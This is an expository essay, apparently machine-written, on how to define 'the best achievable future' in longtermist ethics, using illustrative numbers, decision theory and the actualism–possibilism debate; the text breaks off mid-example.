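# The Best Achievable Future: From When, by Whom and on What Knowledge

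## Three questions behind the phrase "best achievable future"

In moral philosophy and in research on humanity's long-term prospects, the best achievable future is the best course that history could take from some moment on. Writers use it as a standard, judging an actual or expected future by how much of the best future's value it achieves. The claim that humanity might squander its potential depends on some such standard, and so do most definitions of existential catastrophe, which is roughly an event that destroys most of the value the future could have had.

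Whether a future is achievable depends on the starting moment and on who is acting. It may stop being achievable later, or be impossible for anyone to achieve alone. Which future counts as "best" depends on what knowledge is assumed, since the plan that looks best on the evidence can turn out badly. Anyone who says that a future reaches 40% of the best achievable one therefore has to specify from when, by whom and on what knowledge. Different answers can produce very different percentages, even among people who agree on every fact and every value.

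### Why measure the future against a benchmark

A *benchmark* is the future, or the level of value, against which someone measures an actual or expected future. People need one to compare making humanity more likely to survive with making the future better if it does, though they can judge that peace is better than war without one. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even someone confident that survival is good may need to know exactly how good it is to weigh the risk of extinction against other priorities.

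In *Introducing Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century without a near-total loss of value, and that a surviving future would be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing the whole risk would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Raising the surviving future from 10% to 100% without changing the risk would gain 80% of 90%, or 72%. On these numbers, the low value of surviving futures is a problem 36 times as large as the risk. The inputs are illustrative, though MacAskill describes them as close to his own views. The ratio compares only the size of the two problems, and he grants that the quality of the future may be much harder to influence.

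The ratio of 36 depends heavily on what counts as 100%. If the benchmark were one fifth as high, the same surviving future would reach 50% of it. Removing the risk would then gain 10% of the new benchmark and reaching the benchmark would gain 40%, so the ratio would fall to 4. This would happen without any change in the world or in anyone's opinion of how good each future would be.

### A scale for the value of futures

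Percentages of this kind need a zero and a unit. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) set the zero at extinction, meaning an outcome in which no humans remain and no morally valuable successor replaces them. They define other values using gambles. If having a future F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that gives a better future B with probability *p* and extinction otherwise, then F has *p* times the value of B. So F is worth less than half of B exactly when a coin flip between B and extinction is better than F for certain.

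Judging one prospect "better" here does not settle what anyone may do. A person could think the coin flip better and still think it very wrong to take that risk on everyone else's behalf. The method also works only for moral views that rank all gambles over futures consistently. If a view treats some futures as incomparable (neither better, worse nor equally good), there may be no percentage to report.

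A future's share of the benchmark depends on where zero is set. Adding 100 to the value of every outcome, extinction included, doesn't change the rankings of certain outcomes or gambles. But a future worth 30 against a benchmark of 100 becomes a future worth 130 against a benchmark of 200, so its share rises from 30% to 65%. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, avoids this problem by defining the value of humanity's future as the value the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Under this definition, we subtract extinction's new value of 100 from both numbers, which returns the share to 30%.

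If extinction is assigned a value of zero, the *shortfall* of a future is the share of the benchmark's value that it fails to reach. For a future worth V and a benchmark worth B, the shortfall is 1 − V/B. The same quantity is 1 − F in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to MacAskill's essay, where F is the expected value of the future given survival and the benchmark is worth 1. A future worse than extinction has a negative value, so its shortfall is above 100%.

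Shortfall measures distance from a benchmark, so if the benchmark is high enough, even a wonderful future will fall far short of it. Fin Moorhouse, answering readers in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, warned against assuming that a future at a tiny fraction of the benchmark would be barren. It could still be far better than the present world, and the joy and freedom in it would be entirely real.

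People usually have to choose before they know what will happen, so we also need the *expected value* of a course of action, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A course with an even chance of an outcome worth 100 or one worth 20 has an expected value of 60, even though neither outcome is worth 60.

### Two blocs and two plans

Imagine two political blocs that are about to begin developing space. They can follow plan X or plan Y. Which one is right depends on an engineering fact that nobody can check in time, and each has a 50% chance of being right on the evidence. If the blocs jointly carry out the right plan, the future will be worth 100; if they carry out the wrong one, it will be worth 20. They can also hedge by combining parts of both plans, which yields 70 whichever plan is right.

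Committing to either X or Y has an expected value of 60, so the hedge, at 70, is the best choice on the evidence. In hindsight the hedge is never best, because whatever the engineering fact turns out to be, one of the two plans would have produced 100.

All this assumes that the blocs act together. A single bloc, taking as given what the other will do, can secure only 50. One bloc might also seize control of the whole enterprise, after which the best humanity could achieve is 40, even if everyone cooperated from then on. In this example, both figures are the same whichever plan is right, so hindsight does not change them. Such a drop is plausible in space settlement. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the early periods of settlement will involve capturing essentially all the resources that will ever be available, which would leave little for anyone to redistribute later without the holders'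 consent.

One bloc does seize control. It then governs somewhat worse than it could have, and the actual future is worth 30. What share of the best achievable future's value is that?

It depends first on the *time index*, the moment from which the benchmark must be reachable. Nothing above 40 is reachable from a moment after the seizure, but a good deal more is reachable from a moment before it.

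The *agent index* is the person, the group or the whole of humanity whose possible actions determine what is achievable. Before the seizure, the two blocs together could have achieved the hedge, worth 70, but the most either could have secured on its own was 50.

The *knowledge index* is the evidence used to judge what is best. Philosophers call a judgement *ex ante* if it rests on the evidence available beforehand, and *ex post* if it rests on what actually results. The best joint course was the hedge, at 70, when judged ex ante, and the right plan, at 100, when judged ex post.

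| Benchmark | Reachable from | By | Judged on | Value | Share reached | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | before the seizure | both blocs together | what in fact results | 100 | 30% | 70% |
| Evidence | before the seizure | both blocs together | evidence beforehand | 70 | 43% | 57% |
| Single-bloc | before the seizure | one bloc, given the other's conduct | either | 50 | 60% | 40% |
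| Post-seizure | after the seizure | humanity as a whole | either | 40 | 75% | 25% |

The actual future is worth 30 in every row, but that is anywhere from 30% to 75% of "the best achievable", depending on the benchmark. The difference matters once someone sets a threshold. Moorhouse and MacAskill, for instance, call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of their own benchmark, the best feasible future. With a 50% threshold, the two blocs' actual future passes against the single-bloc and post-seizure benchmarks and fails against the hindsight and evidence benchmarks. The coin flip gives the same results. An even chance of 100 or extinction is worth 50, and an even chance of 70 or extinction is worth 35, so both are better than the actual future. With 50 or 40 as the prize, the flip is worth only 25 or 20, so the actual future is better.

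The choice of benchmark matters even to somebody who uses no threshold. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that there is nothing magical about their own threshold, and that moving from 10% to 20% is worth as much as moving from 45% to 55%. If we put the blocs' future, worth 30, into MacAskill's comparison and keep his 80% chance of survival, removing the risk of extinction gains 20% of 30, which is 6, whatever the benchmark. Raising the surviving future to the benchmark gains 80% of the distance between them: 56 for the hindsight benchmark, 32 for the evidence benchmark, 16 for the single-bloc benchmark and 8 for the post-seizure one. Depending on the benchmark, then, the quality of the future is between about one and a third times and nine times as large a problem as survival, which matters to anyone dividing a budget between the two.

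A future can exceed the evidence benchmark but not the hindsight benchmark. If the blocs had committed to plan X and been lucky, their future would have been worth 100, or 143% of the evidence benchmark, even though committing was a worse choice than hedging. Measured against the hindsight benchmark, the blocs fall 30% short even if they hedge, cooperate fully and make no mistakes. The percentage alone does not show whether that shortfall is a failure or only bad luck.

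### Disagreement about value, disagreement about the benchmark

Four people can report 30%, 43%, 60% and 75% for the blocs' future without disagreeing about what makes a future good. In the example, they accept the same values for every outcome and the same probabilities, but each divides by a different number.

Disagreement about value is a separate issue. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody, with war replaced by bargaining and very little suffering even among animals. In an illustrative table, they score it on several moral views. On views where value grows without limit as civilisation expands, the utopia gets 0.0001 of the value of the best feasible future, because it leaves nearly all of the reachable universe unused. On views that place an upper bound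 on value, it gets 0.8. These scores differ by a factor of 8,000 even though the future and the definition of the benchmark are the same, so clarifying the word "achievable" would not reconcile them.

The gambles can show whether people disagree about the benchmark or about value. We can describe some futures fully, without calling any of them "the best", and ask each person which gambles over them are better. If their answers match but their percentages differ, they disagree about the benchmark. If their answers differ, they disagree about value, or about the facts if the descriptions left some open.

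The test also detects the opposite case, in which people agree on a percentage but on little else. Suppose Ana and Ben both say that the blocs' future reaches 60% of the best achievable. Ana values that future at 30 and measures it against the single-bloc benchmark of 50, while Ben values it at 60 and measures it against the hindsight benchmark of 100, so their percentages match only by coincidence. If they are offered a 40% chance of the future worth 100, with extinction otherwise, Ana thinks the gamble is better than the blocs' future and Ben thinks it is worse.

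### What a definition has to settle

The main choice about the time index is whether the moment stays fixed or moves with the calendar. If it moves, the seizure lowers the benchmark as soon as it has happened. Switching from the evidence benchmark to the post-seizure one then raises the share reached by an unchanged future from 43% to 75%, as if the loss had been recovered. A fixed moment avoids this, but someone has to justify the date, and the earlier it is, the more the benchmark includes opportunities that people now alive never had.

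The agent index raises the question of whether humanity as a whole can do anything, since no one decides for both blocs. One can say that together they could have hedged, in the sense that some combination of actions, each open to the bloc concerned, would have produced the hedge. But was the hedge achievable if both blocs were nearly certain to refuse? One can also drop the agent altogether. In a passage comparing moral theories, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses "possible" for whatever the laws of physics and the finite resources in principle within reach allow. That standard allows much more than one bloc, or even both, could be said to have had in their power.

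A definition that appeals to "the evidence" must also specify the knowledge index, meaning whose evidence counts and whether it means what they believed or what they had good reason to believe. Suppose a few engineers in one bloc hold data that put the probability of plan X at 90%. On their evidence, committing to X has an expected value of 92, compared with 70 for the hedge, so the actual future reaches 33% of the best achievable rather than 43%. (Either plan is better than the hedge if its probability is above 62.5%.) If the engineers publish, does the benchmark for everyone rise from 70 to 92, or was it 92 all along?

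The last question applies to all three indices. Suppose that an invention doubles the value of every outcome open to the blocs, raising the actual future from 30 to 60 and the best result in hindsight from 100 to 200. The future is twice as good, but it still reaches 30% of the benchmark. A definition has to specify whether the benchmark rises with the invention or stays at 100, in which case the future reaches 60% of it.

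## Judging by hindsight or by the evidence: decision theory from the 1950s to the 1990s

For the two blocs choosing between plans X and Y, the best achievable future was worth 100 judged by hindsight and 70 judged by the evidence. By the 1960s, decision theorists had a standard account of this difference of 30, which is the most value the blocs should give up to learn which plan is right before they choose.

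### What full knowledge would be worth

Write V for the value that results from an option, which depends on the option and on the state of the world. The blocs' options are X, Y and the hedge, and the two states are "X is right" and "Y is right". Someone who has to choose without knowing the state can do no better than take the option with the highest expected value, max E[V]. Someone who will learn the state first can take whichever option is best in that state. Before learning it, the expected value of being in this better position is E[max V]. In every decision problem,

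max E[V] ≤ E[max V].

The inequality holds because, in each state, the best option is worth at least as much as any other. Averaging over the states preserves this, so E[max V] is at least as high as the expected value of any single option, including the one that looks best on the evidence. The two sides are equal only when one option is best in every state that might be actual. The blocs have no such option. Their left-hand side is 70, from the hedge, and their right-hand side is 100 (half of 100 plus half of 100).

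The difference between the two sides is the *expected value of perfect information*. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) measured the value of information by the rise in expected utility it brings, whereas the engineer Ronald Howard later used the highest price a person should pay for it, according to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*. These measures can give different results for someone who dislikes financial risk. The value scale used here is already defined by gambles, so the right measure is the rise in expected value.

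Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprint a 1966 paper in which Howard considers a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If it knows neither number, it should bid 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then imagines a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one number or both. Knowing its cost would raise the company's expected profit by only 1/96. Knowing the rival bid would raise it by 27/96, because the company could then bid just below its rival whenever the contract was worth having. Knowing both would raise it by 29/96, which is more than the two gains combined.

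So we can't always divide the value of full knowledge among individual facts. If a future falls short of the hindsight benchmark because people were ignorant of several facts, there may be no answer to how much of the shortfall each gap in their knowledge caused.

No clairvoyant exists, but the calculation shows that the company should never pay cost accountants more than 1/96, since no study of its costs could be worth more than certainty about them. Howard compared clairvoyance to the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine whose efficiency no real engine can exceed. He wrote that both provide "bench marks against which practical realizations can be tested".

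### Regret

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage distinguished an option's "loss" from a low payoff. The loss, which most writers now call *regret*, is the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same state of the world. This difference measures what people forgo by not knowing the state in advance.

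| Option | Regret if X is right | Regret if Y is right | Largest regret | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to X | 0 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Commit to Y | 80 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Hedge | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Blocs that hedge know in advance that they will give up exactly 30. An option's expected regret is E[max V] minus its expected value. E[max V] is the same for every option, so the option with the highest expected value has the lowest expected regret. The lecture notes *The value of information* show that this minimum equals the expected value of perfect information.

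Savage also discussed a decision rule that requires no probabilities: choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here the rule favours the hedge, as expected value does. But for the few engineers whose data made X 90% likely to be right, committing to X had a higher expected value than hedging. The rule would still favour the hedge, because the largest regrets depend on which outcomes are possible and not on how probable the evidence makes them. In a preface written in 1971, Savage counted minimax rules, the family that includes this one, among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics he had once hoped to justify.

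Regret and the hindsight benchmark can also both depend on options that the blocs would reject. Suppose the blocs gain a reckless option, Z, worth 160 if X is right and −30, worse than extinction, if Y is right. Its expected value is 65, so the hedge remains the best choice on the evidence. But the hedge's largest regret is now 90, because it misses 160 if X is right, while the largest regret from committing to X is still 80. Adding Z therefore moves the blocs from the hedge to X under the regret rule, although they would not choose Z under either method. The average of the best results in hindsight rises from 100 to 130, while the evidence benchmark stays at 70. Anyone who measures futures by hindsight therefore has to say how reckless a gamble can be and still count as an option, whereas the evidence benchmark is unaffected by a gamble with a lower expected value than the hedge.

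### When the right choice is known not to be best

Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, brought this structure into moral philosophy. Jill, a doctor, is treating a patient for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She should clearly prescribe A, even though she knows one of the other drugs would do more good.

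Jackson used the case to argue about consequentialism, the view that the value of consequences determines what people ought to do. On his version, people ought to do what maximises expected value by their own probabilities, which may not be what would turn out best. He then argued that this can justify giving special attention to family and friends, since people can usually better predict what will help those they know.

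Kolodny and MacFarlane's *Ifs and Oughts* (2010) takes the miners case from Derek Parfit, who credits a footnote in a 1980 book by Donald Regan. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with no evidence favouring either, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. All ten miners live if the rescuers block the shaft they are in, and all ten drown if the rescuers block the other. If the rescuers block neither, the water divides between the shafts and one miner drowns.

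Blocking a shaft saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain. The rescuers ought to block neither, and their regret is then one life wherever the miners are. Kolodny and MacFarlane think most reasonable theories of duty or virtue would agree, so a person need not be a consequentialist to accept the verdict.

It conflicts with *objectivism*, the view that people ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, known or unknown. For an objectivist, the rescuers ought to block the shaft that the miners are in. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in defence of this view in 1912 that people may be justified in saying they ought to do something, without knowing that they ought to, if it is probably best. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that this defence can't help here, because the rescuers are certain that another option would be better than blocking neither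 shaft. They doubt the defence in ordinary cases too. A driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road may have excellent evidence that no car is coming, and hence that speeding through would be best, but she still shouldn't do it.

They quote Allan Gibbard's diagnosis that facts about what is objectively best only rank outcomes, whereas a choice under uncertainty also depends on how far apart the outcomes are. A variant from the blog post *Increasingly Subjective 'Oughts'* (2010) illustrates this. One of options A and B saves ten lives and the other saves none, but the chooser doesn't know which. C saves nine, E saves five and D saves one. On the evidence, C is best. If C instead saves four lives and E saves three, the ranking of the five options stays the same, whichever of A and B saves the ten. But a blind pick between A and B, which saves five on average, is now better than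 C.

An objectivist can reply that prescribing A is wrong, because Jill ought to prescribe the curative drug, whichever it is, but that her ignorance excuses her from blame. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Michael Zimmerman answers that a morally conscientious Jill, whose overriding concern is to avoid doing wrong, would prescribe A. But if objectivism were true, she would be certain that prescribing A was wrong, and a conscientious person doesn't deliberately do what she is certain is wrong. Zimmerman concludes that what people ought to do depends on the evidence available to them.

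An objectivist can reply that some wrongs are worse than others, and that a conscientious doctor might accept the certainty of a small one, leaving a rash half treated, to avoid an even chance of killing someone. This makes objectivism consistent with Jill's choice. But she would then be weighing possible wrongs by their probability on her evidence, so she would no longer be guided by the objective "ought" alone.

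Zimmerman's argument counts against using hindsight to judge how people acted, which limits its relevance to benchmarks. Hindsight may still be a good way to measure how much value there was to gain. Someone can say that the blocs were right to hedge and also that they lost 30 by not knowing the right plan.

These two claims are easy to confuse. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020), another blog post, discusses an argument that begins with the objectivist's claim that the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B. Either way they would block a shaft, so it seems to follow that they objectively ought to block a shaft. The rescuers could know this, but acting on it would be terribly dangerous. The post rejects the inference because "blocking a shaft" includes blocking the wrong one, which would kill everyone. Similarly, in the blocs' case, the best future in hindsight comes from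 committing to a plan, but committing to a plan can also lead to a future worth 20.

Kolodny and MacFarlane are mainly interested in a related puzzle about conditionals. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A. If they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems that the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B, which contradicts the verdict that they should block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q", is not generally valid for such conditionals. Caso (2026) still discusses the proposal in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*.

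The danger for benchmarks is clear without settling the logic. If X is right, the best the blocs can achieve is 100, and the same is true if Y is right. One of the plans is right, but it doesn't follow that the best they can achieve on their evidence is 100. Supposing that X is right adds that fact to the evidence, and the blocs don't have it. Inferring 100 in effect replaces max E[V] with E[max V].

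### Evidence that someone else has

The alternative, which Kolodny and MacFarlane call *subjectivism*, is that people ought to do what is best in light of what they themselves know at the time. This gives the right verdict for the rescuers, but it has trouble accounting for advice. Suppose someone who knows that the miners are in shaft A hears the rescuers say that they ought to block neither shaft. She will naturally disagree and tell them to block A. But if "ought" depended only on the rescuers' knowledge, she would be contradicting a claim she knows to be true.

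Kolodny and MacFarlane raise two objections to the proposal that "ought" has one sense relative to the facts and another relative to the agent's evidence. The first is that the adviser and the rescuers would mean different things by "ought" and so wouldn't be addressing the same question. The second is a case for which two senses aren't enough. In this case, the adviser doesn't know where the miners are, but she understands how the water flows. She knows that blocking A will save nine, whereas blocking B or blocking neither will save either all ten or none. She says that the rescuers ought to block A. That can't be best in light of all the facts, since some other option would save all ten, and it isn't best on the rescuers' evidence, which still favours blocking neither. Her advice would require a third sense of "ought", and another adviser's might require a fourth. Jackson had already complained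 of an "annoying profusion" of oughts.

The evidence benchmark likewise depends on whose evidence is used. It was 92 on the engineers' evidence and 70 on everyone else's, and both figures are correct. The engineers' figure is the right one for advising the blocs, while the general figure is fairer for judging a choice the blocs made without the engineers' data. Kolodny and MacFarlane also consider the view that the context of a remark determines which evidence is relevant, possibly including evidence that nobody has gathered yet. They reject this view as an account of "ought", but ungathered evidence still matters to any agent who can wait for it.

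### Evidence still to come

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses decisions in which waiting might bring better information. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a simple version of the model. A planner decides whether to preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is irreversible. The planner is uncertain about the later benefits at first but will know them by the start of the second period.

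Suppose that developing the land now brings 10 in the first period and preserving it brings nothing. In the second period, developed land is worth 60, while preserved land is worth either 100 or 0, with equal probability. A planner who replaces the uncertain benefit with its average of 50 will expect to develop the land in the second period even if it is preserved in the first. The planner therefore values developing now at 10 + 60 = 70 and waiting at only 60, and chooses to develop now.

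The calculation leaves out what the planner will learn. If the land is still wild in the second period, the planner can keep it when preservation proves to be worth 100 and develop it for 60 when preservation proves worthless. Waiting is therefore worth 80 on average and is the better choice. The increase from 60 to 80 is the *quasi-option value* of preserving the land, the value of future information to someone who has kept the choice open. In general it is E[max V] minus max E[V] for the second-period decision, so it is never negative, by the inequality for perfect information. Fisher admits that replacing uncertain benefits with their average may seem irrational, and says generations of cost–benefit analysts, himself included, have done it.

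Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that quasi-option value is distinct from the value of the information in the decision as a whole. In the land example, the planner would obtain 70 without the prospect of learning and 80 with it, so the prospect improves the whole decision by only 10, half the quasi-option value. The measure that the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment is also 10 here. Fisher argued that this measure was equivalent to quasi-option value, but his derivation drops terms that cancel only if waiting is also the better choice when learning is ignored, which it isn't in this example. Traeger (2014) later set out the exact relation in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Quasi-option value measures what learning is worth given preservation, while the Dixit–Pindyck measure gives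 the net value of preserving when learning is possible.

The case for keeping the land wild depends on the combination of uncertainty, irreversibility and, as the OECD stresses in its account of cost–benefit analysis, an opportunity to learn more. For cases where waiting and learning are both free, the lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* give a theorem that it is strictly better to postpone a final decision if the evidence might change it. The theorem also implies that a person should be willing to wait until the losses from waiting cancel the expected gain.

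The blocs' original problem ruled this out, because nobody could check the engineering fact in time. Suppose instead that they can delay and will then learn which plan is right, but that delaying lowers the value of whatever they do afterwards by 5. They should wait and carry out the right plan, for a value of 95. A planner who ignored the learning would assume that they would hedge after the delay just as they would today, value waiting at 65 and reject it. Even an imperfect test can justify waiting. If it identified the right plan 80% of the time, committing to the plan it indicated would be worth 84, or 79 after subtracting 5 for the delay. If it were right only 60% of the time, committing would be worth 68 even before subtracting the 5, so the blocs should skip the test and hedge immediately for 70.

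The blocs can calculate the figure of 95 today, without hindsight, while they still think each plan equally likely to be right. It is the value of a *policy*, a rule for what to do now and how to respond to what they learn later. We can define the *best-policy value* as the expected value of acting as well as possible from a given moment onward. If the blocs have to fix their whole course today, the best they can achieve is 70, and the actual future, worth 30, reaches 43% of it. If they can wait and respond to what they learn, the best-policy value is 95, and the same future reaches 32% of it. Both benchmarks use the same present evidence, so a definition based on "the evidence" also has to specify whether future learning counts.

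If it does count, the definition must also specify how well the blocs will use what they learn. Suppose there is an even chance that, after accepting the loss from waiting, they will quarrel over the result and hedge anyway. Based on a forecast of their conduct, waiting is then worth 80, the average of 95 if they respond well and 65 if they hedge. The best-policy value is still 95 if responding well is in their power, but that may depend on whether we are considering one bloc or both.

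## Achievable by one agent or by all together: the debate since 1976

If the two blocs wait for the engineering result, they may quarrel over it. On the figures already given, waiting is worth less than hedging today if they have less than a one in six chance of responding well. Someone judging by what the blocs are likely to do would then choose hedging. Yet the best course open to them is still to wait and then respond well. It is unclear whether their likely failure to do so should limit what counts as achievable.

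Moral philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly using examples of one person who could do something good but wouldn't finish it. The same difficulty arises when several people could do something good together but none could do it alone.

### One person and her later conduct

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the debate to a 1968 argument by Héctor-Neri Castañeda that utilitarianism contradicts itself. If doing A and B together is best, he reasoned, a utilitarian ought to do each of them, so each must be better than every alternative, including the other. In one reply, Harold Zellner pointed out that the first step of the best course may be worse than an alternative if the person wouldn't take the second.

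Holly Goldman, who later published as Holly Smith, built a theory around such cases in 1976. In her example, Jones could go to the office, attend a faculty meeting and vote for a language requirement, which would be best. But if she went, she would in fact discourage a student there from seeking psychiatric help, which would be worst. Staying at home to write lectures would fall in between. Goldman's theory implies that Jones ought to stay at home.

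The standard example is now Professor Procrastinate, which Goldman introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). A student asks Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If she agrees but doesn't review it, the student will get no job. Procrastinate is able to write the review, but if she agreed, she would freely choose not to. We can give the three outcomes values of 10, 6 and 0.

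*Possibilists* hold that a person ought to do whatever belongs to the best course she could follow over the rest of her life, even if she won't follow it. Procrastinate therefore ought to agree to write the review. *Actualists* hold that a person ought to do whatever would turn out best given how she would actually act afterwards, so Procrastinate ought to decline. Both can accept that she is able to agree and write the review, but they disagree about whether doing so is one of the options by which we should judge her choice today.

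For a possibilist, then, the best achievable outcome is worth 10, and for an actualist it is worth 6. The actualist figure isn't simply a prediction, because Procrastinate can fall short of it. If she agrees and then neglects the paper, the outcome is worth 0, below both benchmarks. If she declines, she reaches 100% of the actualist benchmark and 60% of the possibilist one.

The main objection to possibilism is that following its verdicts can lead to the worst outcome. Possibilism implies that Procrastinate ought to agree to write the review, however terrible the results of her later neglect would be. A friend who knew her well would surely tell her to decline. Possibilists reply that good advice can be false. Fred Feldman imagined a child who always does the opposite of what he is told, when hundreds of lives depend on his turning right. We shouldn't tell him to turn right, but he still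 ought to do so. Possibilists can add that Procrastinate has a conditional obligation to decline, given that she wouldn't write the review.

Possibilists object that actualism lets people escape obligations by having a bad character, and can even require them to do wrong. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he is able to kill nobody on either day. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill one person today.

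This objection is especially serious for a benchmark. If the murderer kills one person, he reaches 100% of the actualist benchmark, and the worse his dispositions are, the easier the benchmark is to reach. The share reached can rise merely because the person has become less willing to do good, much as it rose after the seizure when the time index moved forward.

A possibilist benchmark has the opposite weakness. Anyone who uses it alone will miss events that make good conduct unlikely but not impossible. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson give the example of Andy, who can donate to charity tomorrow after spending tonight either playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer. Both courses are equally good, so possibilists must permit either, but Andy will donate only if he reads Singer. If he plays video games, his possibilist benchmark doesn't fall, because he could still donate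 even though he won't. Likewise, the best-policy value of waiting for the blocs stays at 95 whether their chance of responding well is 90% or 1%.

### What she can secure today

In 1978 Goldman revised her view, holding that a person has the relevant ability to do something later only if she would do it if she now wanted to. Douglas Portmore developed a related view, *securitism*, in 2011. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, call a set of acts *securable* for a person at a time if she can then form an intention that would lead her to perform it.

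In the original example, no intention that Procrastinate could form today would result in a review, so securitists agree with actualists that she ought to decline. Suppose instead that she could decide today to agree and write the review, and that she would then do both. But suppose also that, if she agreed, it would in fact be because she had decided to make a false promise. Goldman's 1976 theory still implies that she ought to decline, because she wouldn't write the review if she agreed. Her 1978 theory implies that she ought to agree and write it. The best achievable outcome is therefore worth 6 on the earlier theory and 10 on the later one.

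Securitists treat the parts of a person's future that she can't now secure as fixed circumstances of her choice, like other people's conduct. She therefore can't use an intention she could change today as an excuse, though she can still use a settled disposition as one. Critics, including Timmerman, object that securitism still sometimes requires vicious acts.

Jackson and Pargetter instead accepted both that Procrastinate ought to decline and that she ought to agree and write the review. She can't do both, which seems to refute their view. They replied, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that she can still do everything she ought to. If she agreed and wrote the review, agreeing would not have led her to neglect it, so she would have had no obligation to decline.

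Their two verdicts answer different questions, one comparing agreeing today with declining today and the other comparing whole courses of action. Another post, *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), quotes their view that the right set of options "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to". The drawback is that they have to deny an attractive principle, that someone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them.

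The list of options can also be too coarse. Suppose a man can go to work, gamble at home or, worst of all, kill someone at home, and that he would kill if he didn't gamble. If his options are "gamble" and "don't gamble", gambling comes out best, even though he could go to work. Jackson and Pargetter can answer that, judged against the longer list, he also ought to go to work. This is awkward as an account of obligation, because the man wants to know which verdict takes priority, but it is less troubling as an account of benchmarks, provided that anyone who reports a percentage also states the options behind it.

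### "Do the most good you can"

*Hybrid* views apply actualism to one kind of "ought" and possibilism to another. Timmerman and Cohen (2016) defended two such views in *Moral Obligations*. In *Effective Altruism’s Underspecification Problem*, Timmerman (2019) applied one of them to effective altruism, the project of using evidence and reason to benefit others as much as possible. Effective altruists often say that people should do the most good they can. Timmerman argued that this instruction is incomplete until they choose between actualism and possibilism.

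One of his examples is Selfish Sally, who has $500. If she buys a concert ticket today, the profits will save two lives. If she keeps the money, she could donate it tomorrow and save three. But whatever she intends today, tomorrow she would buy a ticket instead, and by then the purchase would save nobody. The most good she can do is save three lives according to a possibilist and two according to an actualist, so buying the ticket today achieves either two thirds of the best she can do or all of it.

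Timmerman found both assumptions in effective altruists' advice. William MacAskill recommends careers that people will enjoy, because unhappy workers tend to burn out and achieve less. This advice treats a person's likely reactions as fixed, as an actualist would. But effective altruists criticise donors who choose charities close to their hearts over more effective ones. An actualist might defend such a donor, since giving to a favourite cause may motivate her to keep giving in later years.

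Both views face difficulties even when applied consistently. A possibilist might have to invest all her money and plan to donate it on her deathbed, even if she would then give nothing. An actualist would have to say that Partying Pete, a millionaire who would otherwise spend his fortune on blood diamonds, ought to gamble it away in Las Vegas, though it is hard to believe that this is the most good he can do.

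Timmerman proposes that moral obligations are possibilist, while practical guidance should be actualist. Sally is obliged to keep the money and save three lives. Since she won't, she practically ought to buy the ticket today and save two. She still acts wrongly, but less badly than she otherwise would.

Some effective altruists could answer that they have already chosen. Singer told Timmerman in correspondence that he endorsed actualism, which completes the instruction but commits him to the actualist verdict on Pete. Effective altruists could also answer that career advice was never meant to define the best a person can do. Timmerman notes that Singer's remarks may reflect a two-level utilitarianism, which separates the standard for right action from the rules people should live by. If so, advice about burnout is consistent with a possibilist standard, and the charge of contradiction is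 much weaker. But anyone who gives this answer also concedes that "the most good you can do" has to serve two purposes, and that a single figure may not serve both.

Timmerman points out that someone who takes up effective altruism without believing it obligatory still needs to know which options count, so calling it only a voluntary project doesn't help either.

### Two people and two buttons

Other people's conduct can limit what is achievable, just as a person's own later conduct can. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) imagined two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button to push or leave alone and cannot influence the other's choice. Their possible outcomes happen to have the same three values as Procrastinate's above.

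| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

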